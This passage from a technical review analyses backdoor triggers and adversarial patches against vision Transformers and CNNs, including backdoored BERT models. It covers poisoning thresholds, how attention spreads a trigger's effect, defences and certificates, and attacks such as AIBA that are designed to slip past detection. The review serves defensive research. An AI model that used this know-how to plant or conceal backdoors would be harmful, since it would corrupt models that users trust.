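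Another attack can help separate the effect of designing a trigger on a CNN from the effect of the victim's architecture. In *The Eminence in Shadow*, Feng, Pu and colleagues (2026) optimise a faint pattern that makes very different pictures produce similar internal features. Pictures carrying this trigger fall in a region of feature space that few ordinary pictures occupy, so a handful of poisoned examples is enough to assign that region to the target class. They poisoned 0.01% of the training set, or five pictures for CIFAR-10.

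They tested three CNNs and three Transformers: ViT, a simplified ViT called SimpleViT, and CCT, which combines a Transformer with convolutions. The table gives the lowest and highest attack success rate (ASR) over three datasets, with both correctly and incorrectly labelled poisoned samples.

| Victim | Trigger optimised on the victim's architecture | Trigger optimised on another architecture |
|---|---|---|
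| Three CNNs | 94.3–100% | 96.2–100% |
| Three Transformers | 93.8–100% | 87.4–99.8% |

When the attacker optimised the trigger on the same architecture, the attack success rate on Transformers exceeded 99% in 14 of 18 tests. So Transformers have no general resistance to backdoors at low poisoning rates, at least when the trigger covers the whole image.

The second column is more useful for interpreting *IU*. For the Transformers, the other architecture was always ResNet-34. In one set of tests, Feng and colleagues changed only the architecture used to design the trigger and kept the attacker's data similar to the victim's. The ASR on the Transformers fell by between 0.2 and 9.6 points. On CIFAR-100 with incorrectly labelled poison, for instance, ViT's ASR fell from 100% to 92.1%. The victim had the same attention layers in both cases, so the drop came from designing the trigger on a different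 architecture.

These losses are much smaller than the ViT's deficit in *IU*. The two attacks differ in too many ways to say why, but training a network on 1,000 triggers, with only a few pictures for each, leaves less room for error than training it on a single trigger. A weak ViT could also account for some of the deficit.

### What a poisoning rate measures

The defence paper *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* reports what looks like striking resistance. It fine-tuned three pretrained ViTs on ImageNet with BadNets triggers, which are local. The results before any defence were as follows.

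| Model | Length of each token vector | Attention heads per layer | ASR at 1% poisoning | ASR at 10% poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-T | 192 | 3 | 0.19% | 97.9% |
| ViT-S | 384 | 6 | 0.15% | 98.1% |
| ViT-B | 768 | 12 | 97.0% | 97.3% |

The paper tested no poisoning rate between 1% and 10%, so its results don't show that the two small ViTs needed ten times as much poison as ViT-B. The threshold for the small models could be 2% or 9%, and ViT-B's could be far below 1%.

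Attention is an unlikely explanation. All three models have 12 Transformer blocks and split the image into patches of the same size, so a small trigger takes up the same share of the tokens in each. If dilution over patches had protected ViT-S, it should also have protected ViT-B. Model size fits the results better, perhaps because a larger network can learn the trigger with smaller changes to its weights. The paper does not include the same test on a CNN, so it provides no evidence that ViTs need more poison than CNNs.

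I suspect the length or settings of fine-tuning matter too. One per cent of ImageNet is about 12,800 images, roughly ten times the size of an ordinary class. Subramanya and colleagues backdoored ViT-Small with only 600 poisoned images, so it is hard to see why a similar model would need more than 12,800 unless the trigger or the training was quite different.

The defence's results also hint that attention layers can learn such a trigger easily. The defence trains a small branch alongside the main network so that the branch absorbs the backdoor, then removes the branch. When the branch for a ViT was a single Transformer block, the ASR of the remaining network was 2.69%. With three blocks, it was 0.08%. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* concludes that one block can capture nearly all of the backdoor.

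The same poisoning rate can also mean very different things in different papers. In *IU*, a rate of 0.16% is about 2,000 images, but only two for each trigger. The number of examples per trigger and their share of the target class are probably better indicators of how hard the learning task is than the overall rate.

The answer also depends on the target ASR. When the curve is steep, two models can look far apart at one target and close together at another. Wang and colleagues chose 85%, and on CIFAR-10 their ViT went from 76.0% at a poisoning ratio of 10% to 85% at about 12%. An attacker satisfied with 75% would have needed less poison, but we can't calculate how much more the ViT would need than the other models at that level without the full curves for all of them.

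A measured threshold is at best an upper limit on what an attacker needs, because a better trigger may need less. Yuan and colleagues' attention-optimised trigger did need less on DeiT-T. Someone choosing an architecture needs to know the threshold for the best trigger available against each model. Wang and colleagues compared ViT-Base with ResNet-18 using a trigger they had designed to exploit residual and dense connections, so their 12% probably overstates how much poison an attack designed for a ViT would need.

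## Measurements inside the network

Most of the experiments so far recorded only the network's final answer. If a pattern fails to change the label, it may have faded as it passed through the layers, or it may have reached the last layer intact and pushed the features in a harmless direction. Researchers have to look inside the network to tell these cases apart. Some only observe, by recording how much attention a patch receives or how far it moves the activations (the numbers that a layer outputs). Others intervene by restoring part of the clean network state and checking whether the attack still works. Interventions are much better evidence because they show what the attack depends on.

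### One attention layer, before and after

The most direct measurement of a local pattern comes from robotics. In *TAPDreamer*, Lu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) attacked controllers that learn to predict both the robot's actions and how the scene will change. These controllers share a public image encoder. Encoders of this kind are mostly convolutional, but this one has a self-attention layer near its end that works on a 14 by 28 grid.

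Lu and colleagues optimised a square patch, covering about 6.5% of the camera input, to change the encoder's output as much as possible over all positions. The patch reduced one controller's success rate on 40 simulated tasks from 97.65% to zero, while a random patch of the same size in the same place reduced it to 81.45%.

To trace the change, they ran each scene with and without the patch and subtracted the activations. Let $\Delta X$ be that difference at some layer, and $\Delta X_O$ the part of it at positions outside the patch. They report

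$$\frac{\lVert \Delta X_O\rVert_F^2}{\lVert \Delta X\rVert_F^2}$$

which is the share of the squared change that lies outside the patch. If the patch's own position moves by 3 units and nine other positions move by 1 unit each, the share is 9/18, or 50%. The table gives medians over 48 scenes.

| Patch | Attention layer's input | Attention layer's output | Encoder's final output |
|---|---|---|---|
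| Random | 0.7% | 0.8% | 1.3% |
| Optimised | 0.7% | 70.8% | 79.4% |

Before the attention layer, even the optimised patch had affected almost nothing outside its own area. A single attention layer then spread the change across the whole scene. The patch covers 36 of the 392 positions, so the share outside it would be about 91% if the change were spread evenly. The measured share was 70.8%, so the patch's own positions still move about twice as far as the others, on average.

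The share says nothing about the size of the change, since a patch that barely moved any activation could also have a high share. Lu and colleagues therefore examined what the attention layer does with the patch. Its output is $H = U + AVW_O$, where $U$ is the input that the skip connection carries past the layer, $A$ holds the attention weights, $V$ the value vectors, and $W_O$ is a learned output map. The patch changes the output by

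$$\Delta H = \Delta U + (A\,\Delta V + \Delta A\,V + \Delta A\,\Delta V)\,W_O$$

The three terms in brackets come from changed values under the old weights, changed weights on the old values, and the two changes together. The joint term was the largest of the three for the optimised patch but was small for the random patch.

A hypothetical example shows why the joint term can be so large. Suppose an altered token's weight rises from 0.5% to 50% and its value vector changes by 10 units. At the old weight, the change in value would shift the output by 0.05 units. The joint term, which is the change in weight times the change in value, adds 4.95 units. In the earlier one-layer derivation, this product is part of the term that fixed-weight mixing lacks.

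The restoration test checks whether the attack depends on this product. Lu and colleagues kept the patched input on the skip connection and, in separate runs, replaced the attention weights, the values, or the whole attention branch with those from the clean scene. Each time, about 33% of the change in the encoder's output remained, mostly near the patch, and about 32% of the change in the robot's commands. Since restoring either the weights or the values worked as well as restoring the whole branch, the attack needed both changes at once. They do not report whether the robot could complete its tasks again after the restoration.

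Restoring clean attention left the random patch's effect on the encoder's output practically unchanged, with a ratio of 1.000. If attention had been cancelling the patch, restoring clean attention should have made that effect larger. In this layer, attention apparently neither spread nor suppressed the random patch, and the skip connection passed it on.

The change was also nearly the same in direction and size at all positions outside the patch, much as if each had copied the same vector from the patch. Its direction hardly depended on the scene. When Lu and colleagues inserted average patch keys and values from one task into the clean activations of a new scene, they largely reproduced the effect of the real patch.

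These results show that attention can spread the change caused by a patch designed for this purpose, but not how often an ordinary adversarial patch has this effect. The encoder also isn't a ViT, and nobody ran the same attack on a version without the attention layer. Optimisation might have produced a patch that damaged that version in some other way.

### Why a high attention weight is not proof of influence

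Tae and Lee (2026), in *DRIFT*, recorded attention weights in $\pi_0$, a Transformer-based model that controls a robot from camera images and a written instruction. They placed a patch 32 pixels wide over the gripper in the wrist camera's image, covering about 2% of it. They had optimised the patch to disturb the first step of the model's action generation, using an objective with no term for attention. The patch made the robot fail 99.8% of the tasks it could otherwise complete, compared with 3.7% for a random patch.

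In a task with the instruction to pick up a black bowl, Tae and Lee measured how the word "bowl" distributed its attention over the 256 image tokens of the wrist picture. The patch touches nine of these tokens, which would receive 3.5% of the attention if it were spread equally. Without the patch, they received 1.7%. With it, they received 28% to 33% at three early moments of the failed attempt, eight to nine times the equal share. Under the simplified formula from the theory section, nine tokens reach 30% once their scores exceed all the others by about 2.5, so an attack doesn't need extreme scores to draw this much attention.

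The measurement covers only one task and averages over all layers and heads, so 30% could mean a moderate share in every head or nearly all the weight in a few. Tae and Lee compared the patched run only with a clean one, and a random patch might also have drawn more attention than a bare gripper. They also did not restore the clean attention weights, so the robot might have failed even without the shift in attention.

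An attention layer multiplies each token's value vector by its attention weight, so a token's effect on the output depends on both the weight and the vector's distance from the average of the others. If the vector equals that average, the token can have 94% of the weight and the output will hardly change. A token with 1% of the weight and a value vector 100 units from the average shifts the output by about as much as a token with 50% of the weight and a distance of 2 units. Later layers can also be insensitive to a shift in that direction.

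After the first layer, the token at the patch's position contains information from other patches, and other tokens contain information from the patch. A deep layer can therefore give the patch's position little weight and still receive the patch's content through other tokens. This mixing is also a reason for caution about the attention maps of Gu and colleagues, in which attention moves onto adversarial patches.

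Text Transformers show a similar concentration. *A Study of the Attention Abnormality in Trojaned BERTs* (Lyu, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) compared clean and backdoored versions of the language model BERT, with words or phrases as triggers. In some heads of the backdoored models, most of the attention from other tokens shifted to the trigger, largely regardless of the surrounding text. This is evidence against the idea that attention automatically dilutes a short trigger in a longer input, but it doesn't establish that the trigger causes the wrong answer only through those heads.

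Low attention to a trigger is also unreliable evidence that the network suppresses it. Liu and colleagues trained vision transformers on a faint patch trigger, with a penalty for any difference between the attention maps of clean and triggered images. The maps stayed almost the same, yet the backdoor had an attack success rate of 98.7% to 99.99% on four datasets. They say they don't know how the network detects the trigger. This may be partly because the maps average over heads, which could hide a large shift in one head.

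### Swapping out the global context

*Understanding Backdoor Attacks in Scene Graph Generation via Global Context Pathway* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, presented in November 2026) combines attention maps with an intervention. A scene-graph model lists the objects in a picture and the relations between them, such as "man riding bicycle". The researchers planted a backdoor that changes relations involving cars to "in front of". The trigger is a green square, 32 pixels wide, near the bottom left corner of the picture, regardless of where the car is.

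The models predict the relation between two objects from the objects' features and a global context vector. A separate query produces this vector by attending to the whole image. Chang and colleagues ran a backdoored model on an image containing the trigger, but replaced the context vector with the one from the same image without the trigger. They left the object features unchanged.

Net attack success is the rate at which the model predicts the attacker's chosen relation with the trigger present, minus the rate without it. The table lists this beside the share of the context query's attention that falls on the trigger area. The attention figures are for only one of OvSGTR's two versions, the one that can also predict relations absent from its training data.

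| Model and layer | Attention in the clean model | Attention in the backdoored model | Net attack success before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OvSGTR, last layer | 0.17% | 7.7% | 59.0% | 0% |
| RelationFormer, second-last layer | 0.44% | 15.3% | 43.8% | 1.0% |
| RelationFormer, last layer | 0.63% | 0.57% | 43.8% | 1.0% |

In the other version of OvSGTR, net attack success fell from 43.3% to zero. When Chang and colleagues blended the clean and triggered vectors, the attack weakened steadily as the clean share grew. A small square in a corner therefore affected predicted relations elsewhere in the image almost entirely through the global pathway.

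In the backdoored RelationFormer, the query apparently collected the trigger's information one layer before the last. In the last layer, the backdoored model gives the trigger square slightly less attention than the clean model does, so anyone who looked only at that layer's attention map would wrongly conclude that the model ignored the trigger.

The swap shows which route a trained model uses, but other routes may exist. Chang and colleagues also blocked the trigger from the global pathway during training. The backdoor almost disappeared from one version of OvSGTR, but that version also became much worse at its normal task. The other version still learned the backdoor but lost considerable accuracy. RelationFormer learned it too, presumably through the object features, with little loss of attack success or accuracy. Removing global attention would therefore not have protected RelationFormer.

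One result from Chang and colleagues is more favourable to the suppression claim. When they only poisoned the data and trained the models normally, net attack success was between 0% and 0.2%. Two of the three models answered "in front of" too often, but about equally with and without the trigger square. The attack worked only after they added terms to the training loss that rewarded the model for reacting to the trigger. Perhaps a small, distant square is a weak signal for this task. The attack also requires an unusually selective response, limited to relations with cars, which could be hard to learn from any trigger.

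### A direction that stands for the trigger

For ordinary image classifiers, Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, looked for the trigger in the activations themselves. They took public backdoored ViT-B/16 models and ran pairs of pictures through them, identical except for the trigger. With $x^l$ the activations of a clean picture at layer $l$, $x_t^l$ those of its triggered copy, and $n$ the number of pairs, the trigger direction is the average difference:

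$$r^l = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x}\left(x_t^l - x^l\right)$$

The average difference in activations was computed for the class token alone and for all tokens together. Changing the activations along the direction of this difference tests whether it affects the label. Finding a difference is weak evidence by itself, because an average difference always exists.

Karayalçin and colleagues added the direction to clean pictures to see whether they would turn into the target class. They subtracted it from triggered pictures to see whether the correct label would return. They also removed it from the network's weights. With $\hat r$ scaled to length one, each matrix $W$ that writes into the tokens becomes

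$$W_{\text{new}} = W - \hat r\,\hat r^{\top} W$$

after which no layer can write anything along $\hat r$. The averages below cover 33 models whose backdoors had an ASR of at least 90%.

| Intervention | Pictures assigned to the target class | Triggered pictures classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None, triggered pictures | 97.7% | 2.1% |
| Direction added to clean pictures, class token only | 67.6% | not applicable |
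| Direction added to clean pictures, all tokens | 93.7% | not applicable |
| Direction subtracted from triggered pictures, class token only | not reported | 21.3% |
| Direction subtracted from triggered pictures, all tokens | not reported | 53.8% |
| Direction removed from the weights, triggered pictures | 6.7% | 64.7% |

Removing the direction lowered accuracy on clean pictures by less than one point. The only clear failure was with a blended trigger on CIFAR-100. For a local BadNets trigger on the same dataset, at a poisoning rate of 5%, removing the direction lowered the ASR from 78.7% to zero and raised accuracy on triggered pictures from 18.7% to 80.7%, close to the model's accuracy on clean ones. In these networks, the backdoor evidently depends on a trace of the local trigger that lies mostly along a single direction.

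The layer at which the trace reaches the class token depends on the trigger. Changing the class token in the early layers generally had no effect. Deeper in the network, adding the direction began to produce the target class, and this change took place within two or three layers. It came earlier for faint triggers that differ from picture to picture, such as the warping attack WaNet, than for fixed patches. The researchers found the same order in a DeiT-S and a Swin-S that they fine-tuned themselves (Swin has no class token, so they used the average of all tokens). In both models, adding a BadNets direction to the class token or average worked only in the last few layers, while a WaNet direction worked from roughly the middle on.

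Karayalçin and colleagues suggest that each token can detect a faint, spread-out change by itself, whereas a fixed trigger needs detectors tied to particular positions. Their blended trigger covers the whole picture but behaves like the patches, which complicates any simple contrast between local and global. The important property seems to be that the same pixels always appear in the same place.

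Information about a trigger can reach the class token late without having been suppressed in the early layers. Adding the all-token direction of a fixed trigger produced the target class from the first layers on, so the later layers could still use the information. For a fixed patch, this test is weaker than it sounds, because the average difference in the first layers is little more than the patch itself, and adding it is nearly the same as pasting the trigger onto the picture.

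Karayalçin and colleagues also compared the trigger directions with the changes that an ordinary whole-image attack causes. They used PGD with a limit of 8 brightness levels on CIFAR-100 models with 5% poisoning, and examined images that the attack had pushed into the backdoor's target class. In the sixth layer, the similarity between the attack's change and the trigger direction was 0.68 for WaNet and 0.03 for BadNets, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. A faint perturbation of every pixel can therefore activate the internal signal of a faint, spread-out trigger, but it barely activates that of a visible patch. This is another reason not to infer resistance to local patterns from whole-image attacks.

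The study's averages have a selection effect because they leave out models in which the backdoor worked poorly, and a network that had suppressed its trigger would be among those. The study also has no CNN for comparison. Its results explain how ViTs carry triggers they have learned, but cannot show whether ViTs learn triggers less readily than CNNs do.

### Noise in a backdoored DeiT

Ren, Luo and Li (2026), in *APEX*, report a difference between architectures that might seem to support the claim. They added random noise to the activations of trained networks and repeated the prediction up to 1,000 times per picture. With enough noise, the predictions no longer depend on the picture, only on the network's bias toward certain classes. Clean networks spread their predictions over many classes, while backdoored CNNs predicted the attacker's target class almost every time.

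In a backdoored DeiT-small, by contrast, predictions at first concentrated on the target class as the noise increased, but partly spread out again at higher noise levels. Ren and colleagues interpret this to mean that poisoned features in Transformers distort local regions without dominating the whole.

"Local" here refers to regions in the space of possible activations, not to a small area of the picture. The test does not use the trigger, so it can't show whether attention weakens one. The mathematical argument for why noise should reveal the network's biases assumes a plain stack of layers with ReLU activations and no attention or layer normalisation, so it gives no firm prediction for DeiT. Deeper CNNs also concentrated more strongly on the target class than shallow ones, and the test included only one size of DeiT, so it is hard to say how much of the difference comes from attention.

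### Where a pattern works, and how far its effect reaches

A local pattern can have a global effect but work from only one position. The clearest case is a patch optimised by Lu and colleagues. In the top left corner of the camera view, it changed the encoder's output everywhere and stopped the robot from completing any task. When they moved the same patch to another corner, the robot succeeded 93.5% to 95.0% of the time. A new patch optimised for each corner made the robot fail every time, so the other corners were equally vulnerable, and the original patch failed there because its pixels were specific to the top left corner.

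Backdoor triggers vary much more. In the trigger-position tests of Liu and colleagues, the average ASR over all patches of a ViT ranged from 1.2% to 100%, depending on the trigger and the dataset. Trigger strength explains part of this range. For a faint trigger in the central patch, the average rose from 67.0% for the weakest version to 98.9% for one eight times as strong. The four corners were the hardest places to activate the faint trigger. Training with the trigger in either of two positions usually raised the average by about 10 percentage points, but two opposite corners gave only 68.8%.

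The design of the trigger also matters. The attention-optimised trigger of Yuan and colleagues averaged at least 99.8% over all positions on each of four datasets, while the patch-sized BadNets trigger averaged at most 14.5%. This makes sense because a pattern that draws attention wherever it appears should depend less on its position. But Liu and colleagues trained a trigger to leave the attention maps unchanged, placing it in nine different positions during training, and it averaged 97.7% to 99.99%. Varying the position during training can evidently make a trigger independent of position too.

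In a ViT, only a token's position vector encodes where its patch is, and training may or may not tie the trigger to that vector. A CNN's convolutions don't encode position, apart from effects at the edges. The small CNN that Liu and colleagues tested ended in two fully connected layers, and its trigger failed after a shift of a few pixels. Such layers usually have separate weights for each position, which could explain the failure even if the lack of attention played no part. A CNN that averages over positions before its last layer would be a fairer comparison.

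In DETR, an object detector that combines a CNN with a Transformer, global attention doesn't guarantee that a trigger works everywhere in a picture. In *DETOUR*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) trained DETR to label every object in a picture as a person when a small square appeared in the top left corner. They then moved the square to 144 positions in pictures 640 pixels wide. For squares of 10 to 40 pixels, the average attack success rate (ASR) was 3.6% to 4.4%. Within 80 pixels of the corner, it ranged from 12.8% for the smallest square to 51.3% for one of 50 pixels.

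The 50-pixel square had an attack success rate of 87% when placed in the corner used in training, although the objects it caused the model to mislabel could be anywhere in the picture. Lovisotto and colleagues had also disrupted DETR's detections far from their adversarial patch. DETR's global attention lets a local pattern affect detections far away, but whether the pattern still works after it is moved depends on what the model or the attacker learned about its position.

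## Defences that use attention, and attacks designed against them

A local trigger or adversarial patch often draws a large share of a ViT's attention. This makes the network easier to fool, but it also gives a defender a way to find the pattern. Such defences work best when the network reacts strongly to the pattern instead of suppressing it, and when its attention weights show where the pattern is.

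### Blocking the most influential region

In the defence of Subramanya and colleagues, the deployed model first classifies each incoming picture as usual. An interpretation method then produces a heatmap of how much each region contributed to the label. They used GradRollout for Transformers, which combines gradients with the attention weights of successive layers, and Grad-CAM for CNNs, which builds a coarse map from activations and gradients. The defence finds the small window where the heatmap's total is highest, blacks out that part of the picture, and classifies the picture again. If the blacked-out window covers the trigger, the model should now predict the correct label.

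They tested this on the hidden-trigger attack, a hard case because the network never sees the trigger itself during training.

| Model | ASR before | ASR after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 55.0% | 49.0% | 71.6% | 59.0% |
| ResNet18 | 41.8% | 42.6% | 66.7% | 55.4% |
| ResNet50 | 34.8% | 37.2% | 73.9% | 63.5% |
| PatchConv | 38.4% | 14.4% | 80.3% | 76.0% |
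| ViT-Base | 61.4% | 16.4% | 79.0% | 76.9% |
| CaiT | 81.6% | 31.0% | 81.7% | 74.2% |

ViT-Base was far more vulnerable than ResNet50 without the defence but less than half as vulnerable with it, and it lost only 2 points of clean accuracy. ResNet50 lost 10 points without becoming less vulnerable, probably because the block covered the object instead of the trigger. In the CNN heatmaps that Subramanya and colleagues show, the strongest region misses the trigger even though the attack succeeded.

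PatchConv, whose only attention block comes at the end, had the lowest ASR after blocking. So a network can benefit from this defence without using global attention throughout, and a final layer whose weights show which positions it used may be enough.

The comparison also has a weakness, because it used different heatmap tools for the two families. Grad-CAM's map for a ResNet50 normally has 7 by 7 cells, each 32 pixels wide, which is too coarse to locate a 30-pixel trigger precisely. A better tool might find the trigger in a CNN too. Subramanya and colleagues could not test the defence on ResMLP because they knew of no reliable interpretation method for it. However, ResMLP without a defence had a lower ASR under this attack than CaiT with one.

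The defender has to guess the trigger's size, but blocks 10 to 70 pixels wide all lowered the ASR on patched images. A block of exactly the trigger's size worked best. The defence was much less effective against the warping attack WaNet, where no single region contains the trigger. Blocking the most influential region lowered the ASR on ViT-Base from 41.8% to 36.0%, compared with 39.6% for blocking a random region.

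Training can prepare the model for the blocking. When Subramanya and colleagues blacked out the most influential region of each training picture, the ASR after the test-time defence fell to 12.6%. When they instead removed the corresponding tokens from the input, the ASR fell to 8.0% with test-time blocking and to 42.0% without it. The token-removal results include an accuracy of 88.33%, which is impossible with ten class pairs of 50 pictures each, so they probably come from a different set of pairs and are hard to compare exactly with the others.

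### Dropping and shuffling patches

Doan and colleagues detect triggered pictures without looking at attention weights. They divide the picture into a grid, disturb it at random many times, and count how often the label changes. PatchDrop removes some of the cells, and PatchShuffle rearranges all of them. For a classifier $F$ and random disturbances $R^{(t)}$, the count over $T$ trials is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{1}\{F(x)\neq F(R^{(t)}(x))\}$$

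PatchDrop is suited to detecting local triggers. A ViT usually recognises a clean picture with a few cells missing, so the label rarely changes. A triggered picture loses the attacker's label whenever PatchDrop removes the cell containing the trigger. If the trigger lies inside one cell of an 8 by 8 grid and PatchDrop removes six cells per trial, this happens in about 9% of trials. Over 100 trials, the label changes about nine times, compared with perhaps one or two for an easy clean picture, so the detector flags pictures whose label changes unusually often.

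PatchShuffle suits triggers that cover the whole picture. Shuffling destroys the shape of the object, so the label of a clean picture changes often. In a picture with a blended trigger, every cell still carries a piece of the trigger, and the ViT keeps responding to it. The detector therefore flags pictures whose label changes unusually rarely, the reverse of its rule for PatchDrop. It sets both thresholds using fewer than 1,000 clean pictures, at the 90th percentile of label-change counts for PatchDrop and the 10th for PatchShuffle.

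The first figure in each table cell is the share of triggered pictures the detector caught, and the second is the share of clean pictures it wrongly flagged. The ReFool trigger looks like a faint reflection over the whole picture.

| Trigger and dataset | ViT | ResNet18 | BiT |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, CIFAR-10 | 90.1% / 0.5% | 88.8% / 10.7% | 90.0% / 12.3% |
| BadNets, GTSRB | 94.9% / 1.2% | 93.8% / 10.0% | 93.9% / 7.1% |
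| BadNets, TinyImageNet | 95.8% / 35.3% | 99.0% / 43.5% | 98.6% / 57.4% |
| ReFool, CIFAR-10 | 90.0% / 16.8% | 48.9% / 10.7% | 79.1% / 33.1% |
| ReFool, GTSRB | 84.1% / 4.4% | 80.2% / 3.4% | 83.3% / 7.9% |
| ReFool, TinyImageNet | 90.9% / 12.3% | 12.0% / 4.0% | 5.1% / 1.1% |

With the local trigger, detection rates were similar for all three models, and the ViT's advantage was its lower rate of false alarms. That advantage comes from the ViT's tolerance of missing patches, which is a different property from suppressing a malicious one. Doan and colleagues write that the defence wrongly flags less than 3% of clean pictures on ViTs, but their own results for TinyImageNet show about 35%, which would make the defence of little use. The higher figure is hard to explain, because the two thresholds should together flag at most about 20% of pictures like those used to set them.

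The same counts can be used to clean a poisoned training set. Doan and colleagues trained a model for 50 epochs, removed every picture flagged by the counts, and trained again. On CIFAR-10, the ASR of the patch trigger fell to about 10% (chance level with ten classes) for the ViT and BiT, and to 15.8% for ResNet18. The ViT kept its clean accuracy, while ResNet18 lost 4.5% because the filter had also removed many clean pictures.

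### Flatter attention and altered tokens

Two other defences are meant to weaken the pattern inside the network. Gu and colleagues proposed Smoothed Attention, which divides every attention score by a temperature $T$ greater than one before the softmax. In the worked example from the theory section, a single altered patch with a score lead of 8 received 94% of the weight. At $T = 1.3$, its lead shrinks to 6.15 and its weight falls to 71%. The weight of a patch that held 50% falls to 23%.

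Gu and colleagues show the gain only as a curve, for temperatures from 1.0 to 1.3. Over that range, an adversarial patch fooled DeiT-tiny and DeiT-small less often, and clean accuracy hardly fell. LeViT also improved, while Swin barely changed, as expected if one patch can't dominate its attention. Smoothing may not be a lasting defence, because an attacker who raises the patch's score lead by 30% exactly cancels a temperature of 1.3. The attack in this test also had no attention term in its objective. The later attack of Lovisotto and colleagues, which targets attention scores directly, would be a harder test.

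*STRAP-ViT* (Chattopadhyay, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) scrambles unusual tokens before they reach the first attention layer. It turns each token into a probability distribution with a softmax and measures its distance from a reference distribution for clean images. The distance is the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and has a fixed upper limit. The defence selects the two to eight tokens farthest from the reference and applies to each a random combination of transformations that shrink or flatten its values. It requires no training.

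On ViT-B/16 and ImageNet, the defence lowered clean accuracy only from 80.5% to 80.1%. The table gives accuracy under three patch attacks.

| Attack | 40-pixel patch, no defence | With STRAP-ViT | 50-pixel patch, no defence | With STRAP-ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Patch | 3.6% | 78.8% | 1.2% | 78.3% |
| LaVAN | 7.4% | 79.2% | 0.3% | 78.5% |
| GDPA | 31.9% | 77.2% | 12.9% | 76.1% |

If these figures are correct, the defence removes nearly all the damage, but some of the paper's other results give reason for caution. One reported accuracy is 100.3%, which is impossible. The results for two, three and four simultaneous patches exactly match the GDPA results for single patches on both datasets, which looks like a copying error. Chattopadhyay and colleagues say that the altered tokens should cover at least half of the adversarial patch, but in the test with two 40-pixel patches they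 altered only four tokens, which can cover at most 32% of the patches' combined area.

They did test an adaptive attack, which keeps the patch's tokens from looking unusual and optimises the patch to survive the transformations. It lowered accuracy by at most 15% from the clean baseline. They describe this test in one paragraph and give no table, so it is hard to judge how much effort went into the attack.

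STRAP-ViT also relies little on attention. It benefits from how a ViT divides the image into tokens, because the malicious pixels are still confined to a few of them when they enter the network. An equivalent filter for a CNN could work on squares of pixels.

### A trigger that leaves the attention map almost unchanged

Both attention-guided blocking and PatchDrop assume that a triggered picture behaves abnormally. *Attention-Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformers* (Wang, Wang and Jing, 2025) presents AIBA, an attack designed to violate that assumption. Its trigger is a faint perturbation that receives attention, but the attention map of a triggered picture looks much like that of a clean one. With DeiT-Base on ImageNet, AIBA had an ASR of 99.97% and lowered clean accuracy by only 0.26 points.

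They then tested the two defences, and strengthened the blocking defence by letting it black out several of the highest-attention patches instead of a single region.

| Patches blocked | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.97% | 81.5% |
| 1 | 99.93% | 81.5% |
| 4 | 99.80% | 81.4% |
| 8 | 99.26% | 81.0% |
| 16 | 85.18% | 77.5% |

PatchDrop did even worse, flagging a larger share of clean pictures than of triggered ones. Depending on how much of the picture it removed, it caught between 1.7% and 3.8% of triggered pictures and wrongly flagged 9% to 11% of clean ones. PatchShuffle flagged nothing because its threshold came out at zero label changes, and no picture can have fewer than zero.

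The normal-looking attention map may not be what defeated the defences. Wang, Wang and Jing measured the total change each trigger makes to the attention map. They found 0.078 for AIBA and 0.417 for Yuan and colleagues' attention-optimised trigger, but only 0.091 for an ordinary BadNets trigger and 0.011 for WaNet. AIBA's trigger also occupies more patches than any of the blocks covered, so even a defender who knew where it was would have left part of it in place. In addition, the attacker had full control over the training process, whereas in the original tests of these defences the attacker controlled only some of the data.

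Someone who downloads a model can't rule out an attacker of this kind, and a defence that fails when the trigger is larger or fainter than expected offers little assurance. In *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers*, Salman, Jain and colleagues (2021) note that stronger adaptive attacks had already broken several defences against adversarial patches, and give this as a reason to look for guarantees.

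### Certificates from many partial views

A certified defence proves, for a particular image, that no patch up to a stated size can change the label, whatever the patch contains and wherever it is placed. Salman and colleagues get this guarantee by having the network classify 224 masked copies of a 224-pixel-wide image and choosing the most common label. Each copy shows only one vertical strip, 19 pixels wide, which starts at a different column in each copy and wraps around the image's edge.

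A patch can only influence the copies in which part of it is visible. A patch $m$ pixels wide touches at most $\Delta = m + b - 1$ strips of width $b$. If $n_c$ is the number of votes for the winning label $c$, the certificate requires

$$n_c > \max_{c'\neq c} n_{c'} + 2\Delta$$

The factor of two is there because each vote that the attacker flips costs the winner one vote and can give the runner-up one.

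For a 32-pixel patch, which covers 2% of the picture, $\Delta$ is 32 + 19 − 1 = 50, so the lead must exceed 100 votes. Suppose "dog" gets 170 votes, "cat" gets 40 and other labels get 14, a lead of 130. In the worst case, the attacker flips 50 votes from "dog" to "cat", and "dog" still wins by 120 to 90. If the votes were 150 to 60, flipping 50 would make "cat" win by 110 to 100, so the picture would get no certificate. There may be no actual patch that flips all 50 votes, so certified accuracy is a lower bound on robustness.

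Salman and colleagues kept the smoothing settings fixed and changed only the network. Against a 2% patch on ImageNet, they certified 31.6% of images with ViT-S and 18.3% with ResNet-50. ViT-S was also about 4 points more accurate without any defence, which explains part of the gap, but most of it seems to come from how well each network recognises an object from a strip showing less than a tenth of the image. Attention can connect the visible pieces from the first layer on, whereas a CNN has to carry the masked area through its layers.

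A ViT can also discard the tokens of fully masked patches, which saves a lot of computation. The smoothed ViT-S took 14 seconds to process 1,024 images, compared with 150 seconds for the smoothed ResNet-50. When only every tenth strip was used, the larger ViT-B took 3.2 seconds.

This result does not depend on attention suppressing the patch. The certificate treats every copy that shows any of the patch as lost, so it would be equally valid for a network that any patch could control completely. Attention helps by making the remaining copies more informative.

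Some certified defences for CNNs take the opposite approach and compute each feature from a small region of the image, so that a patch can affect only a few features. One such defence, PatchGuard, certified 26.0% of ImageNet images against a patch covering 2% of the image.

### Certificates from masking twice

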